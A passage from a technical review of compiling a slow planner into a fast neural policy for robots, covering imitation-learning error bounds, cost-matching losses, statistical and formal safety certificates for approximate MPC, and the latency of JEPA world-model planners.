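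The squared term comes from counting every step the policy spends in breach of the guardrail. The chance that the policy departs from the planner at all is at most Tε, so if only the first breach counts, the added risk over 100 steps is at most 10 per cent. The policy that never learned the guardrail comes close to the Tε limit. Its bound is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 10 per cent, and its actual risk is 9.5 per cent. Either risk would be a concern for a robot that works all day.

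### Querying the planner on the policy's own states

The problem begins in states the planner never visited, so the obvious fix is to find out what the planner would have done there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that does this in rounds.

1. Run the planner, record its states and actions, and train a first policy on them.
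2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the planner on each of those states to find the action it would have taken.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the policy that did best in validation.

In the early rounds, the planner can take some of the actions itself, so a poor policy does not fill the data with useless states.

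The bound for the resulting policy is

J(policy) ≤ J(planner) + uTε + a constant

J is the expected total cost of a run, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to it if the planner takes over immediately afterwards. The term uTε comes from considering runs in which the policy acts for the first t steps and the planner acts for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, which happens with probability ε, and then adds at most u. After T such moves the policy acts for the whole run, so the total increase is at most uTε. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this term is 0.1 instead of 10.

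The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because ε is now the lowest average error that any policy of the chosen type achieves on the states collected over all the rounds, including the odd states that bad early policies reached. If the network is too small to imitate the planner in those states, more rounds will not help. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which is a bowl-shaped error function with a single lowest point. Linear controllers can meet this condition, but deep networks generally do not. The number of rounds must grow in proportion to uT even with unlimited data in each round, and in proportion to u²T² with only a few runs in each. With the smaller number of rounds, the constant may well exceed 0.1, although more rounds reduce it.

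The critical assumption for safety is that u is small. If a robot drifts slightly off course, the planner can correct it within a few steps and u stays near 1, but the planner cannot undo a fall down a staircase. If every step after the fall has a cost of 1, u is about T and uTε is 10 again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on *Super Mario Bros.* with a planner as the teacher. The planner could simulate the game exactly, while the policy was a linear controller that saw only image features. A policy trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of what to do right beside one, and adding more runs did not help. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 units in stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long. In a kart-racing game with a human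 teacher, policies trained by ordinary imitation kept falling off the track however much data they had, but after 15 rounds of training DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off.

DAgger therefore finds dangers caused by the policy's own actions. It is no better than random sampling at finding rare events that do not depend on the policy, such as a child running into the room. It also has to run the policy before it is fully trained. An agent with a world model can do this in simulation, but the states it collects are then only as realistic as the model.

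### When a longer task need not cost more

For years the square seemed to be the price of behaviour cloning, which means training on recorded runs without further queries. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid it with a different loss function. The network outputs a probability for each possible action, and training charges it log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the planner's actual choice. The charge is 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 4.6 for q = 0.01. Summed over a run, it measures how likely the policy was to reproduce the whole run. For a planner that always makes the same choice in the same state, the extra cost is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

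8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, |Π| is the number of different policies the network could represent, and R is the largest total cost of a run. The task length T does not appear in the bound directly, but R can depend on it. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, whereas if only the first breach of a guardrail counts, R = 1 and the bound does not grow with T.

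The proof uses the probability that the policy and the planner disagree at some point in a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the planner's states to the policy's own therefore does not increase it. The earlier result is consistent with this because it fixes the error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of runs.

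The result from Foster and colleagues depends on conditions that distillation may not meet. The network must be capable of representing the planner's policy exactly, but a network that answers in one pass may not be able to reproduce the result of a long search. The network must also use the same parameters at every step, as most do. Under these conditions, querying the planner brings no general improvement, though they say it may help when the network cannot represent the planner's policy. If the planner's choices involve randomness, the bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

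The number of runs required can also be enormous. A network with a million eight-bit parameters can represent up to 256 to the power of 1,000,000 policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 5.5 million. With R = 1, the formula requires about 4.4 billion runs to bring the added risk below 1 per cent. Counting policies this way is crude, and Foster and colleagues have finer measures of a network's complexity. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not worsen as the task grew longer.

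A planner under time pressure may occasionally return a bad action. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher whose action comes from a source of noise with probability η at each step. To match the teacher's noise-free version from recorded runs alone, a learner needs a number of runs that grows as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of steps in a run. For 100 steps, that multiplies the data by 2.7 if η is 1 per cent and by about 38,000 if η is 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, only about one run in 38,000 contains no noisy action. Querying the teacher on the states the policy itself reaches reduces the growth to roughly T², if the learner knows how the noise behaves. This is a good reason to query a planner that uses random search. Querying does not help when the world model is consistently wrong, because the planner will repeat the same mistake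 each time.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

The bounds so far count an error whenever two actions differ at all. Steering angles are continuous, so a policy that is always within a hundredth of a degree of the planner can still have ε = 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a formal example in which the distance between the actions shrinks steadily with more data while the rate of exact disagreement stays at 100 per cent. The earlier bounds still hold in that example, but they are useless because ε stays at 1.

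With continuous actions, the harm from small imitation errors depends on whether the system damps or amplifies them. Simchowitz and colleagues first consider a favourable case, in which the planner is smooth and disturbances die away exponentially with or without control. Even here, they construct problems where every smooth, deterministic policy learned from recorded runs can do badly. In the worst case, the policy's performance falls short of the planner's by an amount at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, or about 1,000 after ten steps, and no type of policy avoids it.

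A system with one variable shows how this happens. Let x be the robot's deviation from its path and a the correction, and suppose the next deviation is either 1.1x + a or −1.1x + a, depending on a property of the robot that is available to the planner but not to the learner. The planner cancels every deviation in one step, so its recorded runs stay at x = 0 and contain no evidence about which case holds. Near zero, a smooth policy behaves like a = kx for some number k. Choosing k = −1.1 cancels the deviation in the first case but multiplies its size by 2.2 at every step in the second. No k brings the factor below 1.1 in both cases, so in at least one of them a tiny initial error grows by at least 10 per cent per step.

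Simchowitz and colleagues also ran an experiment on their stable construction, in which the policy performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out examples fell. Random actions did better than every trained policy because they did not consistently push the system the wrong way.

The result assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics, so it does not directly show that LeCun's compile step fails. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the dynamics could consider only policies that keep the system stable, though finding one may take a lot of computation. An agent with a good world model has this knowledge, and it can also query the planner in states slightly off the path, which the recorded runs do not cover. But LeCun's training formula compares only actions and does not use the world model to check their consequences. Designers would have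 to add that check, which would be only as accurate as the world model.

Other remedies change the data or the policy. If the planner's runs spread smoothly over the surrounding states, for instance because someone added random noise to its actions, cloning has an error bound that grows only linearly with T. This requires a small training error and a smooth planner that keeps the system stable. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and carries them all out before observing the state again. In the experiment, action chunking avoided exponential growth, and diffusion policies, which draw their actions from a learned distribution, also did better than plain cloning. The experiment tested these remedies only on that construction, so they may not work on others.

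For chunks of k actions, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a bound of order (k + 1) to the power T/k, provided that the policy fits the planner over the whole chunk. With T = 100 and k = 10, the bound is about 26 billion, compared with 10³⁰ for single actions. This is still too large to guarantee safety. The paper also finds that a policy gets the same benefit if it chooses each action from an older state. Both methods reduce safety by delaying the robot's reactions. A robot that carries out eight actions at ten per second without new observations will take up to 0.8 seconds to react to a child.

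Designers can also make the actions discrete again, for example by rounding the steering angle to the nearest degree. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the effect of the rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the task. Their proof requires stable dynamics and a policy whose action probabilities change little between neighbouring states, apart from negligible shifts. A planner that switches abruptly from hard left to hard right does not meet the second condition. Cao and Xie also propose a variant that uses a model of the dynamics and does not need this condition.

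The low-level controller that carries out a policy's commands also matters. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studies robots whose policy sets target positions for a controller with adjustable stiffness and damping. The bound on the risk of failure depends on the validation error multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors. A setting with half the validation error but five times the amplification would be worse, so engineers who compare settings by validation error alone may choose the wrong one. The analysis assumes that the policy's errors are independent from step to step, which would not hold if the policy made systematic errors about a guardrail.

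### The average of two safe actions

A planner steers a robot around a post. Passing on the left, at +10 degrees, costs the same as passing on the right, at −10 degrees, and the search returns each answer half the time. Training with squared error looks for the single angle a that minimises

½(10 − a)² + ½(−10 − a)² = 100 + a²

The average squared error is lowest at a = 0, which steers straight into the post. Passing on the left would be safe, but its average squared error is 200, twice that of the collision. With more data, the network becomes more likely to learn to steer into the post.

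Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, describe a control problem in which x and −x are both optimal actions in state x. A network trained on squared error learned to output roughly 0, the average of the two, in every state, although it was large enough to represent either correct answer.

Making the planner consistent helps only partly. Suppose it always passes on the left when the robot is left of centre and on the right otherwise. Any network whose output changes continuously from +10 to −10 must output 0 somewhere in between. Far from the post this may be harmless, since a robot slightly left of centre will steer slightly left and soon leave the middle, but close to the post it may not have time to do so.

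A policy that represents several modes can learn that both +10 and −10 are good and 0 is bad. It must then commit to one, because a robot that picks a side again at every step may alternate between them and still go straight ahead. For this reason, in some designs the network outputs several whole trajectories instead of one action. Fitting the planner's action distribution still does not prove that every action the policy might sample is safe.

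### Matching the planner's cost instead of its action

The post is a problem because squared error favours a steering angle of 0 as a compromise between left and right, whereas the planner's cost function penalises it as a crash. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the planner's cost for training in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*. They insert the network's steering angle as the planner's first move and let the planner optimise the rest. The loss is the resulting total cost minus the planner's own lowest total cost. If the total cost is 10 for passing the post on either side and 60 for driving at it, the loss is 0 for left or right and 50 for straight on.

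This also addresses part of the problem of rare constraints. Vu and colleagues observe that two steering errors of the same size may have very different consequences near sharp bends or active constraints. Close to the planner's choice, the loss for an error of d degrees is about ½hd², where h measures how sharply the cost rises in that state. A two-degree error gives a loss of 0.2 if h is 0.1, and 200 if h is 100. Guardrail states therefore count for more, but only if the training set includes them.

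*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) had already combined this idea with DAgger. In its method, the learner tries an action at a random moment in a run, then observes the cost the expert incurs in finishing from there. The policy learns to choose actions with a low remaining cost instead of simply matching the expert.

Solving the planning problem again for every example in every round of training takes a lot of computation, so Milios and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the planner's total cost from any state. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and the policy learns to minimise the immediate cost plus the estimated total cost from that state. Their planner uses soft constraints, so they can also collect examples inside the obstacle, and the network learns what to avoid from the high penalty there.

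The experiment used a simulated robot that has to get around a circular obstacle, over 500 runs of 100 steps. The policy trained on squared error was inside the obstacle at 861 steps, and the one trained on cost at 108. Both took about four microseconds per decision. Some of the remaining violations were unavoidable because the robot started too close to the obstacle. Training on cost greatly reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

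A policy can also breach the guardrail even when its average gap in total cost is small. In the room with the person, when the guardrail weight is 2, the fast route has a total cost only 2 higher than the slow one, so a policy with an average gap of 0.02 could still take the fast route in 1 crossing out of 100. Raising the weight makes these breaches easier to see in training, but also makes the cost steeper and harder for a network to estimate.

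Milios and colleagues prove that a policy which exactly minimises their loss approaches an optimal one as the number of sampled states grows, but only if some optimal policy is continuous. When there are two equally good ways around an obstacle, generally no optimal policy is continuous, so the proof does not seem to cover the case that motivates the method. For a network trained on limited data, they prove that the system remains stable, with deviations that depend on the size of the errors, if the excess loss stays below a fixed limit in every state. Training lowers the average loss over the sampled states, so to show that the limit also holds in unsampled states, engineers have to bound the network's worst-case loss.

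## Certificates for neural networks that replace a planner

Control engineers have worked on this worst case for decades under the name approximate MPC, in which a fast controller imitates a model-predictive one. In their main method, they decide how large an imitation error they can tolerate, design a planner that stays safe even when something alters its actions by that much, and then show that the trained network never, or almost never, errs by more. The result is a certificate, a proof or statistical test done before the network is used, that this particular network meets a safety condition. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) set out the whole procedure in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* and tried it on a simulated chemical reactor.

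### Designing a planner that tolerates errors

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a person and must not pass a line at 100 cm. Each action moves it a chosen number of centimetres, and an imitation error can add or subtract up to η = 1 cm:

x[t+1] = x[t] + a[t] + d[t], with |d[t]| ≤ η

Here x is the robot's position, a is the planner's action and d is the error. If the planner aims to stop exactly on the line, a single error can carry the robot over it. The engineers therefore tighten the constraint, more so for later steps. The position predicted for k steps ahead must be at most 100 − k cm, which is 99 cm for the next step and 90 cm for the tenth.

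Suppose the planner has found such a plan and the robot carries out the first action with the full error of 1 cm. Every later position in the plan then shifts 1 cm forward. The position planned for step k + 1 was at most 100 − (k + 1), so it is now at most 100 − k. That position is now only k steps ahead, where the limit is 100 − k, so the rest of the plan still satisfies the tightened constraint and needs only a new final step. To ensure that a safe final step exists, the engineers require every plan to end in a region where a simple, known controller can make up for the error, here by backing away 1 cm. If the planner has a safe plan at the start, it will therefore have one at every later step, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility.

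Hertneck and colleagues prove the same for nonlinear systems with several variables, and also that the system settles close to its target. They shrink the range of permitted actions by η as well, so that the planner's action plus the error never exceeds what the motor or valve can do. Many systems damp old errors, and then the constraints need less tightening. If each step multiplies the effect of an earlier error by r, with r below 1, the tightening for k steps ahead is

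ε(1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = ε(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

where ε is the tightening for one step. This never exceeds ε/(1 − r), however far ahead the planner looks. In the reactor, ε is 0.0022 and r is about 0.9956, so the permitted range of temperature and concentration shrinks by about 27 per cent at the end of the 180-step horizon.

The planner's guarantee carries over to the network if the network's action A(s) is within η of the planner's action in every state that the system reaches. A(s) then equals the planner's action plus some d no larger than η, and the planner's proof already covers every such d. The errors don't have to be random or cancel out, so the guarantee holds even for a network that always errs towards the person by the full 1 cm. This is much stronger than the imitation bounds that hold only on average. The constraints here are also hard limits, so a lower task cost can't outweigh them,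 as it can with the weighted guardrails in LeCun's planner.

Engineers have to choose η carefully because a small value makes the network hard to train and a large one heavily restricts the planner. An older way of tightening would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ in the reactor, which no training could achieve. Hertneck and colleagues allow 0.0051 in a coolant flow that ranges from 0 to 2, about 0.25% of the range. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter limit, 0.00026 in a range of 4, for an unstable system with two state variables. With this limit, the tightening barely restricts the planner, but the network needs eight hidden layers with hundreds of units each and six million training examples.

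The simulated drone in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) shows the opposite problem. The paper allows the drone's thrust to be wrong by 3 newtons in a range of 60 and assumes that errors can grow by 5 per cent at each step. With a horizon of 30 steps, the tightening removes 31 per cent of the permitted altitudes and 37 per cent of the permitted speeds. By the same formula, a horizon of 46 steps, or 2.3 seconds, would leave no permitted speed. A planner that also corrects errors within its predictions could slow the growth of errors, but only if engineers can prove that the corrections work.

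### Testing the network on whole runs

To show that the network stays within η, Hertneck and colleagues let it control the simulated reactor from a random starting state until the reactor is close enough to the target for the simple controller to take over. At each step they also run the planner and compare its action with the network's. A run succeeds only if the error stays within η at every step. The test therefore covers the states that the network's own actions lead to, and one large error fails the whole run instead of being averaged out.

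Suppose the engineers make p such runs and observe a failure rate F̂, while the true rate is F. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often luck can make the network look better than it is by t or more:

P(F − F̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2pt²)

For 99 per cent confidence, they set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for the number of runs:

p = ln(100)/(2t²)

With t = 0.01 this is 4.605/0.0002, or about 23,000 runs. The engineers can then be 99 per cent confident that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by no more than 0.01. A margin of 0.001 would take a hundred times as many runs. Hertneck and colleagues use the two-sided form of the inequality, which also limits how far the observed rate can exceed the true one and needs about 26,500 runs for the same margin.

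The network's error stayed within η in 99.87 per cent of 34,980 test runs. This gives 99 per cent confidence that it will do so in at least 99 per cent of all runs from random starting states, and in those runs the reactor provably stays within its limits. In the other 45 or so test runs, the error exceeded η at some point, so the proof doesn't cover them, though the reactor may still have been safe. The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, and the finished network ran more than 200 times faster than the planner.

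Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for any failure rate. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough to show with 99 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Yu and colleagues use a related inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the observed variation into account. With the reactor's figures, it would cut the margin from 0.0087 to about 0.001. But even with the best statistics, the engineers would need about 4.6 million runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one run in a million fails.

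The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Neighbouring steps of one run resemble each other, so the engineers can't count 23,000 consecutive steps as 23,000 trials. They also can't reuse the training runs, since training fitted the network to them, or test many networks and keep one that passes. If each of 20 inadequate networks has a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 18 per cent. The procedure of Hertneck and colleagues runs a similar risk, because it retrains the network after a failed test and, before giving up on a network, enlarges the sample and checks again. Yu and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring a network that passes to pass again on fresh runs.

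The runs in use must also come from the same distribution as the test runs. A robot tested in homes where a child appears in one run out of 1,000 is not certified for a nursery. People may change their behaviour once they know the robot, for instance by stepping in front of it because it always stops. An adversary who can choose the starting state will pick one that leads to failure, so a failure rate below 1 per cent offers no protection.

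### The impact wrench

The impact wrench shows both why engineers want such networks and how easily readers can mistake a test of imitation for a test of safety. The tool tightens bolts by driving a rotating hammer against an anvil up to 40 times a second. If the hammer rebounds too far, it hits the end of its groove, and the vibration wears out the tool and can harm the user. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) designed a planner that chooses the motor torque so that the hammer lands squarely and stays within 12 mm.

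The wrench needs a new torque every millisecond. Even on a desktop processor, the planner took 116 milliseconds on average and up to 326. A network with five hidden layers of 50 units averaged 0.24 milliseconds, about 490 times faster, though its slowest run took 1.64 milliseconds. On the test rig, a small embedded processor ran the network and the rest of the controller at the required 1,000 decisions a second. The planner cannot run on the tool, so the alternative to the network is a simpler controller.

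Benazet and colleagues validated the network with Hertneck's test on 35,000 simulated runs, allowing an error of 2 per cent of the output range. The network stayed within that error throughout 97.99 per cent of the runs, which gives 99 per cent confidence that it does so in at least 97.1 per cent of runs. But the planner's limit on the hammer's position is a soft penalty, and they did not tighten it to allow for imitation errors, so no theorem links an error of 2 per cent to a safe hammer position. The test certifies only that the network nearly always acts like the planner. A separate simulation of 40 impacts provides direct evidence of safety. The planner and the network both kept the hammer within the limit, while the wrench's usual speed controller repeatedly broke it.

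Of the tested systems, the wrench comes closest to LeCun's design, because its planner uses a partly learned world model. A physical model supplies the basic equations, and a second model, trained on measurements, corrects them. Both leave out the impact, because the hammer's rebound varies too much to predict. The simulated runs used the same model as the planner, so they could not reveal the model's errors. On the real wrench, the spring angle at impact settled at about 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. Benazet and colleagues attribute this to a probable mismatch between model and hardware. The bolt offered only moderate resistance in that trial, and even the old controller stayed within the safety limit, so the trial provides little evidence of how the network behaves when the limit matters.

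### Proving the error bound for every state

A proof that covers every state in a region would not depend on how often each state occurs. But engineers know the planner's action only in the states where they have run it. Alsmeier and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to cover the other states. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For any state s, let s* be the nearest training state, at a distance r.

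1. Between s and s*, the planner's action changes by at most L₁r, where L₁ is the planner's constant.
2. At s*, the network differs from the planner by at most the training error e, which the engineers can measure.
3. Between s* and s, the network's action changes by at most L₂r, where L₂ is the network's constant.

Adding these up gives

error at s ≤ (L₁ + L₂)r + e

Alsmeier and colleagues apply this to a simulated reactor with four chemicals. They permit an error of 0.05, a tenth of the action range, and reserve 0.01 of it for e. The planner's constant is about 3.15, and they keep the network's below 3.5 by adjusting its weights during training. The distance r can therefore be at most 0.04/6.65 = 0.006, and they must run the planner on 6.4 million states to put every state within that distance of an example. In 16,000 test states the largest error was 0.00086, nearly 60 times smaller than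 the certified limit, which has to cover the worst case between examples.

The certificate's weak point is that its proof relies partly on a measured estimate of the planner's constant. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it by making small changes to 10,000 states, but the planner might react more sharply between those states. A planner that switches from passing a post on the left to passing it on the right has no finite constant at the switch. Their theorem allows for such switches if every state has a nearby training example on the same side of the switch, but they acknowledge that an evenly spaced set of examples does not ensure this.

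Mixed-integer optimisation can avoid such estimates in simpler cases. It suits networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input. A binary variable can record whether each unit is off or on. Once these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function, so a solver can search through the combinations for the state with the largest error. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the planner is also piecewise linear, so the solver can compare the two exactly. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, cite earlier work that computed both the worst-case error and its Lipschitz constant this way.

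A network with 30 such units has about a billion on-off combinations, and one with 200 has about 10⁶⁰. Solvers can rule out large groups of combinations at once, so they are often far faster than checking each one, but the time can still grow exponentially. Exact methods therefore work best on small networks with few inputs, like those that engineers have verified for aircraft collision avoidance. For nonlinear systems, the solver also usually lacks an exact formula for the planner.

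Semidefinite methods are faster than exact methods but less precise. They replace each network unit with a simple inequality that its output always satisfies, then prove the result for everything that satisfies the inequality. Suppose a robot's deviation x from its path changes by x[t+1] = 0.9x[t] − 0.5φ(x[t]), where φ is a unit whose output always lies between 0 and its input. Each step then multiplies the deviation by a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, so the deviation shrinks toward zero for any such unit. If the 0.9 in the equation were 1.1, the factor would lie between 0.6 and 1.1 and the proof would fail, although the robot might still be stable with the actual unit. With many units, the inequalities go into a matrix with at least one row and column per unit. That means about 10,000 entries for 100 units and 100 million for 10,000 units, so large networks need a lot of computation.

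Vu and colleagues, whose loss function uses the planner's cost, build a certificate of this kind into training. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is negative, that proves deviations die away. They add a penalty to the loss that grows without limit as the eigenvalue approaches zero, and they pull back any update that would push it past zero. When they collect more data with DAgger, they let only certified networks drive, which makes it much less dangerous to try a half-trained policy on a real car. The proof uses a linear model of the car's steering with four state variables. By itself, it doesn't show that the car stays in its lane while deviations die away.

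### Certifying the cost instead of the action

All certificates that compare the network's actions with the planner's work poorly when the planner has several good actions to choose from. A network that always passes a post on the left is safe, but its action differs by 20 degrees from the planner's when the planner chooses to pass on the right. Milios and colleagues criticise Hertneck's method for assuming that training can make the error small enough, which ordinary imitation can't do in such cases.

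Wang and colleagues instead bound how much more the network's plan costs than the best plan, so that left and right both count as correct. In their example, the network plans ten pump settings for two connected water tanks. The extra cost is informative only if the plan also satisfies the planner's constraints, and the network's plans did so for only 38.6 per cent of the 6,372 states in its training set. Small errors were enough to violate the constraints, probably because good plans often run right along a limit and the planner's constraints had not been tightened. A correction applied while the system runs raised the figure to 99.9 per cent.

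Wang and colleagues bound the extra cost of the corrected plans by dividing the starting states into small regions and sampling 165 states in each. With 99 per cent confidence, each region's bound holds for at least 95 per cent of its states. They point out that this alone does not prove that the system stays stable, because a run may pass through states where the bound fails. Hertneck's test avoids this problem by counting whole runs instead of single states.

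### Distilling into a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the network with something easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that distils a policy into a decision tree. Each branching point compares one state variable with a threshold, for example a person's distance with 2 metres, and each end point gives an action. An engineer can follow the branches to see which conditions lead the robot to take the slow route.

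A small tree cannot copy a complicated policy everywhere, so VIPER concentrates on the states where a mistake matters most. It collects states as DAgger does, then weights each one by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If the best action near a post has a value of -10 and the worst has a value of -60, the state's weight is 50. On open floor, where the values might be -10 and -10.1, the weight is 0.1. VIPER's teacher was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but a planner could supply the same information, since it can compute the value of any first action.

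The tree divides the state space into boxes and takes the same action everywhere within a box. If the dynamics are simple and known, a solver can check each box. Bastani and colleagues used this method to prove that one tree never loses a toy version of *Pong* and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For the Atari version of *Pong*, they proved that small changes to the input do not alter the tree's action. In all three tasks, the tree performed as well as the network it came from.

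Engineers can read a tree policy and correct a branch by hand, which restores part of what is lost in compiling. But the tree shows only what the policy does, not the guardrail weight or the predicted outcomes behind the planner's choices. Large trees are also hard to read. A full tree with ten levels of questions has 1,024 end points, and it needs many of them to represent even a simple rule that combines two variables, such as keeping a distance proportional to speed. The Atari tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. With an image, its questions would be about the brightness of single pixels, which would tell an engineer very little.

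### What the certificates require

The systems that engineers have tested or certified in this way are small:

| Simulated system | Numbers in the state | Training examples | Permitted error, as a share of the action range | Average time per decision, planner and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor (2018) | 2 | 1.6 million | 0.26% | 710 ms and 3 ms |
| Impact wrench (2025) | 4 | 1.5 million | 2% | 116 ms and 0.24 ms |
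| Drone altitude (2026) | 2 | 1.2 million | 5% | 42 ms and 0.52 ms |
| Reactor with four chemicals (2026) | 4 | 6.4 million | 10% | 21 ms and 0.59 ms |

Certificates that rely on covering the state space are practical only for systems with few state variables. In the reactor with four chemicals, each variable has a range of 0.4 and every state must lie within about 0.006 of an example, so each additional variable multiplies the number of examples by roughly 67. The planner needs about 37 hours to solve the 6.4 million examples one at a time. With six chemicals, it would need about 19 years. A learned world model may describe a scene with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no feasible amount of computing could cover such a space evenly.

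Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the state, so it requires 23,000 runs whether the state has two numbers or two million. If a planner takes one second per decision and a run lasts 1,000 steps, comparing the network with the planner at every step takes about 266 days on one processor, or less than a day on 300. Engineers could also leave out the planner and count the runs in which the network breaches the guardrail. For large learned systems this is the most practical part of the method, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator and the choice of starting states.

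Tightening the constraints requires knowledge that a learned world model in an open setting does not provide. Engineers need to know how far a wrong action can push the system, how quickly it recovers, and the upper limit on everything else that might disturb it. Alsmeier and colleagues add disturbances of up to 0.001 to their reactor, and a factory can probably keep to such a limit. In a home, someone may spill water or a child may grab the robot's arm. A world model can be accurate on average and still be wrong by an unknown amount in a scene unlike its training data. The designers could assume a generous limit on its errors, but the planner would then quickly run out of permitted plans, as in the drone example.

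The constraint must also be written as a condition on the state. "Temperature within 0.2 of its target" qualifies because the reactor's state includes temperature as a number. A learned state may not contain a number for the distance to a person. A guardrail might compute that distance with another trained network, and a well-chosen guardrail's output will be low only when the person is safe. Even then, a proof would have to cover the guardrail, the world model, the perception module and the compiled policy together.

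Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, attempt such a proof for a controller that sees only camera images. The controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on course in a flight simulator, and keeps a car in its lane in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale model. The vehicle's dynamics are known, and the safety condition is a limit on its sideways distance from the centre line. Nobody can write down how each position looks through the camera, so they train an image generator to produce a picture from the vehicle's position and heading, plus ten numbers for things like lighting and road texture.

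For each sampled starting state, a solver computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach over a given number of steps, for all possible values of the ten numbers. If the whole set lies within the lane, that starting state counts as safe. Hoeffding's inequality then extends the result from the 2,000 sampled states to the distribution they came from. At 99 per cent confidence the margin is 3.6 percentage points, so the guarantee can be at most 96.4 per cent, even if the solver proves all 2,000 states safe. The controller starts as a copy of a simple feedback controller, not of a planner, and further training makes it easier to verify. This training raised the guaranteed probabilities well above those of three other methods for training safe controllers.

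The images are greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels in size. A lane marking is visible at that resolution, but a distant child might fill less than one pixel. The proof also assumes that the generator can closely match every real camera image, which the engineers can check only on the images they have. For the model car, they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. The first generator was too complex for the solver, so Ma and colleagues distilled it into a smaller network, and the assumption has to hold for that network.

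## Experiments in simulated and physical control, with and without a run-time check

Certificates like these need known equations and few state variables. LeCun's design relies instead on a world model that learns from images, and researchers have begun to build and test such planners. Most use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA turns each image into a list of numbers, called its latent state, and predicts how an action will change those numbers without predicting every pixel. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions that the model predicts will lead to a latent state close to the picture's.

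### Why researchers want to replace the search

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot arm picks up and places objects by planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA. The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM): it samples many actions at random, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around them, and repeats. Choosing one action took 16 seconds on a single graphics card, although the planner looked only one action ahead. Choosing an action with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes, so moving one object would take more than an hour. These times would be shorter on faster hardware, but planning further ahead would increase them. A person can walk about 20 metres in 16 seconds, so a plan that was safe when the search began may be unsafe by the time the arm moves.

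Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, timed the parts of a hierarchical planner, whose top level plans in long steps while the lower levels work out the actions in between. On long tasks, search took 96.6 to 97.7 per cent of the running time, so speeding up anything else would have saved almost nothing. In the slowest setting, an episode lasted 92.5 seconds on average.

Slow planning can also make the planner fail. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several planners on tasks where the target or a doorway moves during the run. A standard CEM planner took about 0.77 seconds per plan. It succeeded in 82 per cent of runs when nothing moved and in under 2 per cent when something did. Their own planner took 13 milliseconds and succeeded in 74 per cent of the changing tasks. These tests measured only whether the agent reached its goal, but the slow planner's delay would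 also make it react too late to a moving child.

### How much of the planner remains

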